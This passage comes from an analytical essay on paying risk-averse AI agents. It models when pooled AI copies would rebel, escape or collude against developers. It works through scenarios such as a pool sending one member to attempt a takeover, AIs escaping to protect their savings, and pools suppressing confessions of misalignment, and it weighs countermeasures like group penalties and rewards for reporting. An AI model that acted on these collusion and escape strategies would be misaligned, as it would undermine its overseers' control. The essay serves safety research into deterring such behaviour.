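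The effect depended on the instructions. When both players had instructions to prioritise the common good, all four models contributed less if they believed the opponent was a copy, by between 0.4 and 2.8 points a round. When both had instructions to maximise their own points, they contributed 2.0 to 3.3 points more. (Long and Teplica's text describes a drop in both cases, but their table of averages shows a rise in the second.)

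These differences mostly shrank to less than a point when the researchers reworded the prompt, stopped repeating the rules and no longer asked for reasons. The prompts in both versions also said the opponents were copies of the model, but they weren't. The two-player results suggest that a model's belief about who it is playing with can affect its contributions, but they don't establish a stable preference for copies. A third experiment used real copies in groups of four.

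Okada and colleagues estimated more directly how much an agent cares about its partner's results. In the model that best fitted the agents' choices overall, the average weight on the partner's outcome was 0.21, compared with 0.34 for people. If this weight were the caring weight κ, it would be far above the 6.5% at which CARA copies stop benefiting from a pool for the running gamble. But 42% of the agents had a weight of zero or less. The game also used a different utility function, and the agents had assigned personalities, so we can't use the estimate as κ for copies of a model deployed at work.

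The benchmark choices that models made for others don't settle this either. Opus 5 had a certainty equivalent of 9.10 tokens when choosing for itself, 9.48 for another AI and 7.98 for a person. It was more willing to gamble with another AI's tokens than with its own, which could be because it cared less about the other AI or because it assumed the other AI was risk-neutral.

Training models to be cautious could also change how they reason about copies of themselves. After character training, all four models that Dhoot and colleagues tested agreed somewhat less with evidential decision theory, and three agreed more with causal decision theory. The researchers welcome this because evidential reasoning about copies may move an agent towards risk neutrality, a danger for models that only approximate CARA.

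### Agreements, insurance and the missing experiment

The disaster game gives some evidence about whether models keep to an arrangement that nobody enforces. When copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite played together, nearly every copy contributed exactly 2 units in all ten rounds. Copies of Qwen3-235B contributed for nine rounds, and then almost all contributed nothing in the last. The Qwen groups reached the target in only 2% of games.

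Qwen's cooperation failed only at the end, although in theory a known last round should undermine cooperation from the start. Qwen stopped paying equally often whether or not the group needed its money. Even one Qwen copy made a group much less likely to succeed. Groups of five Gemini copies and one Qwen copy reached the target in 11 of 30 games, whereas all-Gemini groups always reached it.

Long-term sharing between people also relies on reciprocity, and models may have less of it. In Okada and colleagues' experiment, people tended to move towards a partner who had just moved towards them, but the agents showed no detectable tendency to do so. A pool that depends on members rewarding those who pay and punishing those who don't would work badly with agents like these, though a fixed habit of paying could partly replace reciprocity.

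Members might be more reliable if they had a different kind of caution, an aversion to uncertainty about what their partners will do. Qu, Lanzetti and colleagues (2026) trained agents to have this aversion in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*. Their formula is the CARA certainty equivalent, with the partner's choice replacing the coin flip. An agent that leaves all the work to its partner loses badly if the partner stops, so a cautious agent does some of the work itself.

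In their example, two robots push an object towards a target, and each robot's effort reduces its own reward. Risk-neutral robots push the object two thirds of the way on average, while robots with a moderate amount of this risk aversion push it 80% of the way. Qu and colleagues found similar effects in a small experiment with language models. But their proof that caution reduces free-riding covers only two players. In a pool of a thousand, a member's effort does little to protect it if the others stop working.

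*Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026) comes closest to testing insurance, with a simulation of firms that adopt AI. Insurance covered 82% of the market when a language model made the firms' decisions and 41% when fixed rules did. On average, 1.3 firms went bankrupt with the language model and 4.7 with the rules. Language models will evidently pay someone else to take a risk. But these firms bought cover from insurers, so the simulation didn't test whether they would set up a pool themselves or pay one another's losses.

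There seems to be no published experiment in which copies of one model could agree to share the results of a gamble and researchers then observed whether the winners paid. Such an experiment would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could confirm that a single copy refuses the running gamble, then offer one each to 20 copies that can send each other messages and money. If ten won, each winner would owe $800 to the losers. Asking the models beforehand whether they would pay wouldn't be enough, because several models in the disaster game answered questions about the payoffs correctly without changing how they played.

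## Whether pooling would make paid AIs willing to rebel

Forethought wants developers to pay AIs a wage that the AIs lose if they rebel, because a risk-averse AI should prefer a fairly safe wage to a gamble on rebellion. But a pool of risk-averse AIs accepts many gambles that each member would refuse alone, so its members might try to share the risk of rebelling too.

Pooling doesn't make a rebellion more attractive if it succeeds or fails for all the AIs at once, and paying them as a pool may even cost less than paying them individually. Pay deters rebellion much less when one AI can take the risk for the others and only that AI loses its wages.

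### What it costs to buy one AI's cooperation

Consider an AI with α = 0.01 that can either rebel or cooperate. Rebellion has a 50% chance of bringing it unlimited wealth and a 50% chance of leaving it with nothing. The developer promises it x dollars for cooperating, but the AI thinks there is only a 51% chance that the developer will pay.

CARA utility never rises above 1, so rebelling has an average utility of at most 0.5. Cooperating has an average utility of 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)), which is higher once x passes 100 × ln(51), or $393.18. Forethought rounds this up to $394. More generally, if p is the chance of payment and q is the chance that rebellion succeeds, the offer must be above

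(1/α) × ln(p / (p − q)).

A risk-neutral AI with the same doubts would want at least 98% of what it could win by rebelling, because a 51% chance of 98% is worth about as much to it as a 50% chance of everything.

The price for the cautious AI depends heavily on how far it trusts the developer.

| Chance that the developer pays | Offer needed against a 50% chance of unlimited wealth |
|---|---|
| 50% or less | no offer is enough |
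| 51% | $394 |
| 60% | $179 |
| 75% | $110 |
| 90% | $81 |
| 100% | $69 |

The AI values the 50% chance of unlimited wealth at only $69. The other $325 of the $394 offer compensates it for the risk that the developer won't pay.

No wage is enough to deter an AI from rebelling if it thinks the rebellion is more likely to succeed than the developer is to pay. Forethought accepts that this may rule out deals with extremely powerful AIs, and hopes that less powerful AIs will do the safety research needed to align the extremely powerful ones. The calculation also assumes that an AI stays cautious when the stakes are enormous, but the models Zhang and colleagues trained still gambled about three times in ten.

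### A rebellion that everyone wins or loses

To add pooling to this example, suppose a thousand self-interested AIs can rebel together, with a 50% chance that they all succeed and share unlimited wealth. If they fail, they all get nothing. If they cooperate, the developer has a 51% chance of paying them all and a 49% chance of paying none of them.

Each AI then faces the same choice as before, because a thousandth of unlimited wealth is still unlimited and its utility is still at most 1. If the rebellion fails, no member has winnings to compensate the others. The developer therefore needs to offer each AI $394, or $394,000 in total, whether or not they pool.

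The prize doesn't have to be unlimited for this to hold. If a successful rebellion brought each AI only $1,000, the necessary offer would be just 23 cents lower. A larger pool is also no more willing to rebel, as long as the prize is large enough to satisfy every member.

Each AI that joins a rebellion puts its own wages at risk too, so the total the pool could lose grows with its membership, unlike in a single gamble of fixed size.

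### When payments fail separately

Now suppose the joint rebellion is the same, but the developer's failures to pay are independent. For example, one AI's payment may get lost, or a reviewer may wrongly reject another AI's work. Each AI still has a 51% chance of being paid, and the thousand AIs agree to divide whatever they receive.

About 510 of them will get paid, so each member can count on roughly 51% of the promised wage, x. A member prefers this to rebelling if 0.51x is more than $69, so the developer needs to offer each AI about $136 instead of $394. For a million AIs, the total offer falls from $394 million to $136 million.

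Even a small pool gets most of this benefit. Two AIs that share their pay need an offer of $171 each, and ten need $141.

Pooling can also make a deal possible. If each AI thinks it has a 40% chance of being paid and the rebellion has a 50% chance of succeeding, no offer will satisfy an AI on its own. A pair that shares its pay would accept $264 each, and a very large pool would accept $173 each. Forethought's condition that payment must be more likely than successful rebellion therefore doesn't apply to AIs that can pool their pay.

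But many of the reasons a developer might not pay would affect all the AIs together. The developer could go bankrupt, change its policy or have lied from the start. The next table keeps each AI's overall chance of payment at 51% and varies how much of the risk of nonpayment is common to all of them.

| Chance that the developer honours the scheme at all | Chance that a given payment then arrives | Offer needed by one AI alone | Offer needed per AI in a very large pool |
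|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51% | $394 | $136 |
| 90% | 57% | $394 | $143 |
| 70% | 73% | $394 | $172 |
| 60% | 85% | $394 | $211 |
| 51% | 100% | $394 | $394 |

Pooling still helps a lot when the AIs have moderate doubts about the developer's honesty. It stops helping only when those doubts account for nearly all the risk.

Sharing could also correct a fault in AIs that training has made too cautious. Forethought warns that such an AI might prefer a 99% chance of stealing $10 to a 51% chance of earning $394. An AI with α = 0.1 would steal. If a thousand of these AIs shared the proceeds of either choice, and their results were independent, they would each receive about $9.90 from stealing or $201 from working, so they would work.

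### Many separate forbidden gambles

Pooling has the opposite effect when the forbidden gambles are independent. Suppose each AI has a sure $100, which it can give up for a 50% chance of a prize that the developer doesn't want it to have. The sure $100 gives it 0.632 units of utility, and no prize can raise the gamble's average utility above 0.5, so an AI on its own refuses the gamble however large the prize.

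In a very large pool where everyone gambles and shares the winnings, each member gets about half the value of one prize. Gambling then beats the sure $100 if each prize is above $200, so the members have become almost risk-neutral about these gambles.

| Members | Offer needed, all paid or none paid | Offer needed, payments fail independently | Prize that tempts each AI to give up a sure $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
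| 1 | $394 | $394 | no prize is enough |
| 2 | $394 | $171 | $309 |
| 10 | $394 | $141 | $211 |
| 100 | $394 | $136 | $201 |
| 1,000 | $394 | $136 | $200 |

The first two columns of dollar amounts are for a joint rebellion, and the last is for separate gambles. With only one partner, an AI that would refuse any prize on its own accepts $309.

Pooling also affects Forethought's argument about outsiders who try to hire the AI away. If an AI thinks the developer has a 51% chance of paying it $394, and an outsider has at most a 50% chance of paying, it will refuse the outsider even if offered the whole universe. But if a thousand pooled AIs each had an offer from a different outsider, with independent 50% chances of payment, they would accept offers above about $402. If they all dealt with one outsider, who would pay either all of them or none, they would still refuse.

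Forbidden gambles may be hard to keep independent. If the first few AIs fail and the developer notices, it can watch the rest more closely, which lowers all their chances of success at once. The pool would do best with many small gambles taken at nearly the same time, or with violations that the developer doesn't connect. So this case seems more relevant to petty theft and cheating than to attempts to take over the world.

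### One AI that takes the risk for the rest

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* discusses AIs that mainly want to score well on whatever determines their reward or deployment. These AIs may want only modest, selfish things, but taking over could become the most reliable way to get them. The essay predicts that selfish AIs will probably find a way to pool their efforts if they have to do so to take over.

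In the online discussion of the risk-aversion proposal, Thornley replies that a salary worth $800 today gives the AI a utility of 0.9997, so it would attempt a takeover only if it thought its chance of success was above 99.97%. He adds that developers could get a lot of useful work from the AI before it became that powerful.

Thornley's figure is right for an AI that loses its whole salary if it fails, and for a pool whose members would all lose theirs, but not for a pool that can have one member make the attempt on behalf of the others. Suppose a thousand AIs each have a secure $800, and one of them can attempt something that would bring the pool unlimited wealth if it succeeded. If it fails, the developer takes away that AI's pay and leaves the other 999 alone.

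The pool's possible loss is then $800, or 80 cents each if the members share it. The attempt is worthwhile for all of them if its chance of success is above

1 − e^(−0.01 × 0.80) = 0.8%.

| Arrangement | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|
| One AI acts alone and loses its $800 | 99.97% |
| A thousand AIs share, and only the one that acts loses its pay | 0.8% |
| A thousand AIs share, and all of them lose their pay | 99.97% |

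Raising wages would be an expensive way to keep pooled AIs from rebelling. If a pool of n AIs could send one member to take a 50% chance at unlimited wealth, the developer would have to pay each member about $69 × n to deter the attempt. That is $69,000 each for a pool of a thousand. For a pool of a million, it is $69 million each, or about $69 trillion in total.

The members would still have to trust one another, though perhaps less than in an ordinary pool. A CARA agent with unlimited wealth loses almost no utility by sharing it, so even very slight concern for the others would make it share. Compensating an AI that fails is harder, because the developer may shut it down. The others would each have to pay it 80 cents in advance and hope that it made the attempt instead of just keeping the money.

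Copies that care about each other's money are harder to tempt this way. If each copy valued another's dollar as much as ten cents of its own (κ = 10%), the attempt would need a 55% chance of success to tempt them. If they cared equally about all copies' money, it would again need a 99.97% chance.

If one copy made a serious attempt to seize power, every copy would probably lose its pay. A developer that caught one copy rebelling would have good reason to stop running the others, because they have the same weights. The whole pool would then share the same loss, and Thornley's figure would be about right. The 0.8% figure is more realistic for an offence that the developer treats as one copy's misconduct or blames on a bad prompt.

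### Security against the developer

The computer engineer Wei Dai raises a different objection. Once an AI has saved a substantial sum, keeping it matters more to the AI than earning a little more. The developer can take those savings deliberately, by mistake or because of a change in politics. Dai argues that the AI would prefer to escape this arrangement and provide its own security, perhaps with the help of other advanced AIs. The AI would risk detection only once by escaping, while the risk of losing its savings to the developer grows with every year it stays.

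Dai compares the developer to someone who seizes an object of great sentimental value to a scientist and makes the scientist work in exchange for the object being kept safe. This arrangement lasts only until the scientist sees a safe enough way to take the object back.

Thornley answers that a CARA agent behaves almost as if it were short-sighted, because it cares about little beyond its next $400. At $10 a day, it would earn that in 40 days, most likely before anything went wrong at the developer. An escape attempt would put that money at risk now. Thornley thinks the AI is more like an employee who earns more than a billion dollars a year and will lose the job if caught undermining the employer.

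The reply seems right about future pay but weaker about savings. Suppose an AI has saved $1,000 and there is a 1% chance that the developer will wipe out its account. By the CARA formula, it would give up $540 to remove that risk. An AI this afraid of losing its money might well want another protector, but it would also fear losing the money in a failed escape attempt.

Pooling could partly protect an AI's savings without the AI having to escape. If a thousand AIs each had $1,000 saved, and each account had an independent 1% chance of disappearing, they could insure one another. The risk would then cost each member about $10 instead of $540. Pooling would protect them against accounting errors and mistaken penalties, but not against the developer cancelling every account, so they would still have the reason to escape that Dai describes. Developers could weaken that reason by having an independent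 trust hold the savings, or by letting AIs spend their pay soon after earning it, so that they have less to protect.

Forethought considers a related worry, that a cautious AI might take over to prevent catastrophes. Suppose there is a 20% chance of an event that is as bad for the AI as losing $2,000. A successful rebellion would prevent the event, while a payment of $394 would offset only part of the loss. If the AI rebels, it has a 10% chance of suffering the full loss, because rebellion fails half the time. If it cooperates, that chance is 9.8%, because the developer fails to pay 49% of the time. Offsetting part of the loss is almost as good for this AI as preventing it, so the AI narrowly prefers to cooperate.

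Sharing makes the preference much stronger if the payments are independent. Every member of a large pool then has about $201 when the catastrophe happens. For a CARA agent, this is as good as facing about a 2.7% chance of the catastrophe without the money. If it rebels, that chance is 10%. AIs that fear the future therefore have a good reason to cooperate and insure each other, provided the developer pays enough of them.

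### Whether cautious AIs would invest their wages

AIs could also gain power gradually by saving and investing their wages. Forethought argues that AIs with α = 0.01 would be so reluctant to hold risky assets that this would be "all but impossible".

We can test this with a simple stock market. Suppose shares return 5% a year more than a safe account, with a volatility of 20%, which is the standard deviation of the yearly return. An AI that puts y dollars into shares gains an extra 0.05y on average, with a variance of 0.04y². If returns are normally distributed, the shares are worth

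0.05y − 0.0002y²

to the AI, over and above keeping the money in the safe account. This is highest at y = $125. The AI would therefore put $125 in the market and keep the rest safe, whether it had $1,000 or $1 million. It would earn an extra $6.25 a year on average.

By contrast, an AI with logarithmic utility in the same market would invest about 125% of its wealth, borrowing the extra 25%. With $1 million, it would hold $1.25 million in shares.

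Pooling doesn't change the $125 each AI would hold in shares, because an AI can already buy a small number of shares on its own and a market fall hits every member at once. A million pooled AIs would hold $125 million, the same total as if they invested separately. That would earn them an extra $6.25 million a year on average, much less than their $36.5 million in wages at 10 cents a day.

A pool would behave differently with a private venture that an AI can't buy in small pieces. Suppose a venture needs $10,000 and has the same average return and volatility as the market, but its result is independent of everything else the AIs own. A single AI with enough money would value it at −$19,500 and refuse. A pool of a thousand AIs would value it at +$480, and each further independent venture would add another $480. Pooled AIs could therefore build a portfolio of businesses that none of them would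 invest in alone.

The claim that cautious AIs would hardly invest also depends on how much they are paid. At 10 cents a day, an AI needs more than three years to save $125, and until then it would want to put all its savings into shares. If developers paid a hundred times as much to leave a margin for error, which Forethought suggests they could afford, the AI would reach $125 in under two weeks and keep nearly all of its later savings safe.

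An AI with α = 0.000001, the level of caution that Forethought thinks might still be enough, would hold up to $1.25 million in shares and need a wage of about $1,000 a day. A large number of these AIs could become major investors without pooling, so developers can't rely on caution alone to keep them from building up wealth.

### Warning shots and confessions

A reader of Forethought's newsletter worried that paying cautious AIs would remove "warning shots", failed rebellions that alert people to the danger while they can still respond. The first AI to rebel might then be one powerful enough to win. MacAskill replied that an AI could instead take payment for showing compelling evidence that it or other AIs were misaligned, which would have a similar effect without the damage.

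Another critic doubts that people would take such evidence as seriously as a real attempt. Thornley suggests letting many people run a simple test. Each would give the AI some money that it could spend freely without consequences and ask it to donate the money to a particular charity. If it bought something else, they would have seen its misalignment directly.

Pooling could make these confessions more expensive. Suppose a thousand copies each have a secure $800, and the developer will stop running and paying the other 999 if one reveals that it is misaligned. A self-interested copy would confess for a $1,000 bonus if it could keep its own pay. But the other copies would lose $799,200 in total, so a pool that could enforce its agreements would forbid the confession unless the bonus was large enough to compensate them all.

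A developer could avoid this by promising to pay the existing copies even after one of them confesses. That would remove the copies' shared reason to keep the secret, and would cost much less than continuing to run misaligned AIs in important jobs.

### What developers could change about AI pay

Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* argues that developers should give AIs the cheap things they want, as long as the AIs aren't caught behaving dangerously and the rewards don't make them less useful or encourage more ambitious goals. When an AI belongs to a pool, the developer also has to decide who gets the pay, who can pass it on and who loses it when one instance misbehaves, and these choices matter a great deal.

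The first step is to pay every instance. An unpaid, self-interested instance has no wages to lose, so it would take any chance at a large prize, and a pool could send it to try without the others losing anything. An instance that is about to end poses the same problem, because it has almost no future pay to forfeit. Delaying part of each instance's pay would help if the instance still cared how the money was spent after it ended. But delayed pay would cost more, since at the 10% discount rate that Forethought uses, $394 today is equivalent to about $633 in five years.

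Developers could also forbid AIs from transferring their pay. Members of a pool then couldn't pay an AI in advance to gamble for them, or compensate it if it lost. But they couldn't insure each other against missing wages either, so the offer needed to prevent a joint rebellion could rise from $136 back to $394 per AI. A developer could avoid this increase by insuring the wages itself, with a fund that covers failed payments.

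A ban on transfers would be hard to enforce because AIs could still do each other favours. One AI could spend its wages on something another wanted, and the developer would have to work out why. Tighter restrictions on spending would make such favours harder, but they would also make the pay less valuable to the AIs. Forethought wants AIs to be able to spend their pay on almost anything, subject to vetting, because developers don't know in advance what a misaligned AI will want.

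If a pool sends one member to take the risk, the most direct countermeasure is to make a whole group lose its pay when any member misbehaves. The serious drawback is that one false alarm punishes everyone. Suppose each AI in a pool of a thousand can earn $800, and the developer wrongly accuses each AI with a probability of 0.1%. The next table shows the minimum chance of success at which the pool would send one member to attempt to gain unlimited wealth.

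| AIs that lose their pay together | Chance that a false alarm costs the group its pay | Chance of success needed, no false alarms | Chance of success needed, with false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 10 | 1% | 8% | 8% |
| 100 | 10% | 55% | 50% |
| 250 | 22% | 86% | 67% |
| 500 | 39% | 98% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 99.97% | 37% |

The largest group is the best deterrent when there are no false alarms. When there are, groups of about 250 do better than one group of a thousand, because an AI that will probably lose its pay anyway has less reason to behave. A developer would therefore have to know how often it wrongly accuses AIs before it could choose the best group size.

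Group penalties may also discourage AIs from reporting each other. An AI that exposed a plan would lose its own pay, unless the developer exempts whoever comes forward. Forethought suggests paying AIs to reveal signals they use to collude, and a reward for reporting would be cheap. In the pool of a thousand, where only the AI that acts loses its $800, a plan with a 1% chance of unlimited wealth is worth about 20 cents to each member, and one with a 50% chance is worth about $69. A member that trusted the developer to pay would report a plan for slightly more than the plan was worth to it, as long as it also kept its future share of the pool.

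## When the owner of many cautious agents wants risk-neutral choices

A pool makes cautious agents willing to gamble by dividing the results among them. Agents that work for a company don't need a pool, because the company takes on every gain and loss. Its owner may want each agent to choose the option with the higher average payoff.

In Outlook Business' *Overconfidence Is Extremely Costly* (2017), the economist Richard Thaler describes teaching 22 executives from a publishing company, each of whom ran one publication. He asked whether they would make an investment with an even chance of gaining $2 million or losing $1 million. Only three said yes. The chief executive, who was in the room, wanted all of them to invest.

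Each investment gains $500,000 on average. If all 22 executives invested and their results were independent, the company would gain $11 million on average, with a 6.7% chance of losing money overall. With only three investments, it would gain $1.5 million on average and have a 12.5% chance of losing money.

### Why the managers refused

Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo offered one explanation in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993). Decision-makers tend to treat each problem as unique. They consider an investment apart from the others the company will make, so a possible loss of $1 million looks serious even though gains elsewhere would probably cover it. Psychologists call this narrow framing. One of Kahneman's later co-authors similarly argues in McKinsey's *What I learned from Daniel Kahneman* that a company should judge a project by how much risk it adds to the whole portfolio rather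 than by its risk alone.

The habit seems common. McKinsey's *A bias against investment?* reports a survey in which executives gave possible losses much more weight than equal gains, whatever their industry or position. Nearly two-thirds of them worked for companies with annual revenues above $1 billion.

Kahneman and Lovallo also described a second, opposing error. People who treat a project as unique ignore how similar projects turned out, so their forecasts are too optimistic. If Thaler's executives thought the investment had a 50% chance of success when the true chance was 30%, the investment would lose $100,000 on average, and their timidity would protect the company. An owner who removes an agent's caution without checking its forecasts could therefore be worse off.

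One of the executives gave Thaler a simpler reason for refusing. If the investment worked, he might get a pat on the back and perhaps a small bonus, but if it failed, he could lose his job. If the bonus were $20,000 and losing the job would cost him $200,000, he would lose $90,000 on average by investing. Even a risk-neutral manager would refuse, however broadly he framed the decision. The story is therefore weak evidence about the executives' attitudes to risk, and may mostly show that the company punished failure much more than it rewarded success.

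On a CARA model, the chief executive should want all 22 investments because the company can easily absorb a loss of $1 million, not because there are 22 of them. A CARA company would accept one of these investments if its risk tolerance were above about $2.1 million. Below that, it would refuse all 22, for the reason Samuelson gave about his colleague's hundred bets. With a tolerance of $20 million, it would value each investment at about $444,000 and all 22 at about $9.8 million.

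McKinsey's *Overcoming a bias against risk* advises mid-level managers who make many small investments to be risk-neutral, but says caution makes sense for large, one-off investments that could put the whole company in financial trouble.

### Whom a machine stands in for

The chief executive can reasonably set the policy because the company bears the losses. It is less obvious who should set it for a machine that takes risks with other people's money or lives. Johanna Thoma calls this the moral proxy problem in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*. A machine that can't be morally responsible for its choices makes them on behalf of someone else, who could be its user or a designer or regulator who controls thousands of machines.

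Thoma's first example is an automated rescue centre that can send its team to only one of two accidents. At the first, the team is certain to save one person. At the second, it has an even chance of saving three people or nobody. Many human coordinators would choose the first, and that choice seems neither irrational nor immoral.

Going to the second accident instead of the first saves either two more lives or one fewer, so the choice has the same structure as Thaler's investment, with lives in place of millions of dollars. Suppose a designer has to choose one policy for a hundred independent cases. Always going to the second accident saves 150 people on average, compared with 100 for always going to the first, and the chance that it saves fewer than 100 is only about 1 in 2,300.

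In the other example, a self-driving car approaches someone stumbling at the roadside. If it stays in its lane, it has a 0.3% chance of killing that person. If it changes lanes, it has a 0.1% chance of a crash that kills two people in another car. Thoma expects many drivers to stay in their lane because that rules out killing two people. But over 100,000 such incidents, staying in lane kills 300 people on average and changing lanes kills 200. The chance that changing lanes kills more people is roughly 1 in 10,000.

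The argument runs as follows:

1. A machine without moral responsibility of its own acts for people who have it.
2. Someone who faces a single risky choice may reasonably be cautious, even if every life counts equally.
3. A designer settles a great many such choices at once, and their outcomes are largely independent.
4. Over that many choices, the option with the higher average almost certainly gives the better total, so a cautious policy would be unreasonable.
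5. A machine that acts for the designer should therefore be risk-neutral, while one that acts for a user should be able to share the user's caution.
6. These two answers conflict, so someone has to decide whom the machine acts for.

The fourth step depends heavily on how close the two options are. Thoma also considers a second accident with only a 34% chance of saving three people. Going there still saves slightly more people on average (1.02), but over a hundred such choices, always going there has a 46% chance of saving fewer. The designer would have to control more than 33,000 such choices before that chance fell to 0.5%. A national regulator of self-driving cars might have that many cases, but a rescue service almost certainly wouldn't. The third step is also doubtful for copies of one model, which may all misjudge the same kind of accident.

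Designers have mostly settled Thoma's question without considering it. They usually aim to build a machine that maximises the average of some measure of success. If that measure counts every life equally, the machine is risk-neutral about lives, so in practice it follows the designer's view.

### Users who bear the losses

A cautious user might object to a risk-neutral machine, and Thoma points out that making every machine risk-neutral gives that user no reason to agree, because it doesn't change the odds or outcomes that any one user faces. This differs from design problems in which everyone gains from a common rule. For example, if each owner of a self-driving car could choose between a selfish and an altruistic setting, all of them might choose the selfish one and all be worse off, so they would welcome a rule that imposed the altruistic one.

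The objection is strong when money is at stake. Suppose a thousand people, each as cautious as the AI in the running example, own AIs that manage their savings, and the designer makes all the AIs accept the running gamble. The users gain about $200,000 in total, but nobody receives that total. About 500 users lose $600 each, and every user has taken a gamble that they value at −$531. The total would matter to them only if the winners compensated the losers, which would turn the users into a pool.

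When lives are at stake, the objection is weaker than it seems, because the people who bear the risk should prefer the designer's policy. Suppose you know that you are one of the four victims in the rescue example, but not which one. Your chance of survival is 25% if the team goes to the first accident and 37.5% if it goes to the second. In the driving example, someone who could equally be any of the three people at risk faces a 0.1% chance of death if the car stays in its lane and about 0.07% if it changes. The designer's policy overrules the coordinator or the driver, who has to live with the result but is not one of the people at risk.

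Thoma takes that burden seriously. Users are closer to the harm than designers are, and they may feel responsible for a choice they would never have made. It also seems unfair to blame them for that choice. But if users set their own machines to be cautious and more people die as a result, it seems unfair to blame the designer for the total number of deaths.

People reasonably disagree about how much risk to take, which is a reason to let users choose, and machines could come with adjustable risk settings. When a designer has to choose for users whose attitudes are unknown, one principle is to follow the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. This makes the combined outcome almost certainly worse. Under the opposite policy, governments and technology companies take control of decisions that people used to make for themselves. Thoma doesn't settle which drawback is greater.

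### Matching an agent to its user

Rethink Priorities' *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* introduces three papers on this choice by Hayley Clatterbuck, Clinton Castro and Arvo Muñoz Morán. They contrast an AI agent that acts as a proxy for its user with one that is more like a tool the user buys off the shelf. A proxy should share its user's attitude to risk, while a tool could come with one chosen by its maker. Developers have their own reasons to set limits, since a reckless agent could expose them to lawsuits and damage their reputation.

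To match an agent to a user, developers have to find out how cautious the user is. The researchers consider having the agent imitate the user's past choices, describing the user's attitude to risk in the prompt, or building a model of the user's preferences. They conclude that some ways of collecting the necessary data are much more reliable than others.

An agent that learned by imitating Thaler's executives would refuse most good investments, because it would copy decisions that they made partly out of fear for their jobs. If the company then replaced the executives with the agent, the agent would still refuse those investments, even though that fear no longer applied.

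An agent that respects its user's caution shouldn't simply apply its own. Suppose the user has a risk tolerance of $100,000 and the AI has one of $100. The running gamble is worth +$197 to the user and −$531 to the AI, so an AI that applied its own tolerance to the user's money would refuse a gamble the user wants to take. At this size, the user and a risk-neutral designer almost agree, but they disagree when the stakes are a thousand times larger. A gamble with $1 million to gain and $600,000 to lose has an average payoff of $200,000, but the user values it at −$531,000.

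### Paying a cautious agent to choose neutrally

Forethought thinks risk-averse AIs could be about as useful to a company as risk-neutral ones, and compares them to hedge fund traders. Most traders are cautious with their own wealth, but their bosses want them to be closer to risk-neutral with the fund's money, so the funds design salaries and bonuses to encourage this.

The simplest scheme is a flat wage. If an AI gets the same pay whatever happens, the company's gambles don't affect the AI's own resources, so it has no selfish reason to refuse them. The company may then only need to tell it to choose the option with the higher average payoff. But a flat wage also gives the AI no selfish reason to work carefully. Holmström studied this problem, known as moral hazard. Smith notes that the usual remedy, leaving managers with some of the risk, can make them too cautious for the company.

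A company could instead give the AI a fixed share of its results. The AI would then judge the gamble in the running example as a member of a pool does, refusing it with a 10% share and accepting it with a 1% share. A small enough share works for any particular gamble, but the AI becomes cautious again when the stakes grow.

A bonus that rewards gains and ignores losses makes an AI too willing to take risks. An AI that received 10% of every gain and paid nothing towards losses would accept a coin flip in which the company either won $1,000 or lost $10,000.

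The company can avoid both problems by setting the AI's pay in units of utility instead of dollars. Suppose it wants the AI's utility to be 0.3 if the company breaks even, and to rise or fall by 0.05 for every $100 the company gains or loses. With α = 0.01, a utility of u requires a payment of −100 × ln(1 − u) dollars, which gives the following amounts.

| What happens | Company's result | AI's utility | AI's pay |
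|---|---|---|---|
| The AI gambles and loses | −$600 | 0 | $0 |
| The AI refuses | $0 | 0.3 | $35.67 |
| The AI gambles and wins | +$1,000 | 0.8 | $160.94 |

Gambling gives the AI an average utility of 0.4, so it prefers gambling to refusing. It would be indifferent to a coin flip that won or lost the company $600, as a risk-neutral owner would be.

The pay for refusing determines the AI's choice. If pay rose linearly from $0 to $160.94 with the company's gains, refusing would earn the AI $60.35, a utility of 0.453, so it would refuse the running gamble. Under the utility scheme, each extra dollar the company gains earns the AI a larger bonus than the one before, which offsets the smaller value the AI puts on each extra dollar of its own pay.

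A CARA agent's choices don't depend on its wealth, so the company can use the same pay table for each independent gamble and add a fixed wage on top. The table fails if one coin flip decides two gambles running at the same time. The AI would accept only one, because taking both would give it an even chance of earning nothing from either. The company would have to base the AI's pay on the combined result. The table also can't cover a gain of $1,400 or more, because the AI's pay would have to provide a utility of at least 1, which no amount of money can do. A company that expected gains that large would have to give less utility for each dollar of gain.

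The company also has to know α. It could avoid needing to know α by paying in lottery tickets, a method that experimental economists have used for decades. Suppose the AI can win a prize of $100. Its chance of winning is zero if the company loses $600, 100% if the company gains $1,000, and rises linearly in between. Refusing the gamble gives the AI a 37.5% chance of the prize, and accepting gives it a 50% chance. Any agent that wants the prize will accept, however cautious it is.

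Forethought points out that when only two payments are possible, every AI just tries to raise its chance of the larger one. It treats this as a limitation, because such payments can't teach an AI to be cautious. Its own proposal, Payment-Augmented Reinforcement Learning, links pay to the scores that AIs receive in training. Reinforcement learning makes an AI more likely to repeat whatever earns a high average score, called its reward. Forethought would pay the AI so that each unit of reward adds the same amount of utility. Leaving out discounting, the payment is

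P = (1/α) × ln(1 / (1 − βr × e^(αA))),

where r is the reward, A is what the AI already has, and β sets how much utility a unit of reward is worth. If each success adds 0.3 units of utility, an AI that starts with nothing receives about $36 for the first success, $56 for the second and $139 for the third. A fourth would take its utility above 1, so trainers have to choose a smaller β if they expect more successes.

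The scheme could solve a problem with routinely asking cautious AIs to make risk-neutral choices. Forethought worries that ordinary training for useful skills may reward attitudes to risk that conflict with the caution developers want. If pay follows the formula, the behaviour that earns the most reward on average is also what a CARA agent would choose based on its own pay. The AI can then practise being risk-neutral about the company's results while staying cautious about its pay.

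### How cautious the company should be

So far, the owner has wanted risk-neutral choices, but the company might have good reasons to be cautious. Smith describes three schools of thought about which risk attitude a company should use. Some advisers use the risk attitude of whichever manager makes the decision, and one rule of thumb sets an oil exploration unit's risk tolerance at a quarter of its annual budget. Others recommend one tolerance for the whole company, such as 20% of its market value. Finance theorists usually want companies to maximise their market value and ignore any risk independent of the rest of the economy.

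The first approach can repeat the problem at Thaler's publishing company. A unit with a $40 million budget would have a $10 million tolerance. It would refuse an even chance of gaining $10 million or losing $6 million, because it would value that gamble at −$910,000. A company worth $10 billion that followed the 20% rule would value the same gamble at about $1.98 million.

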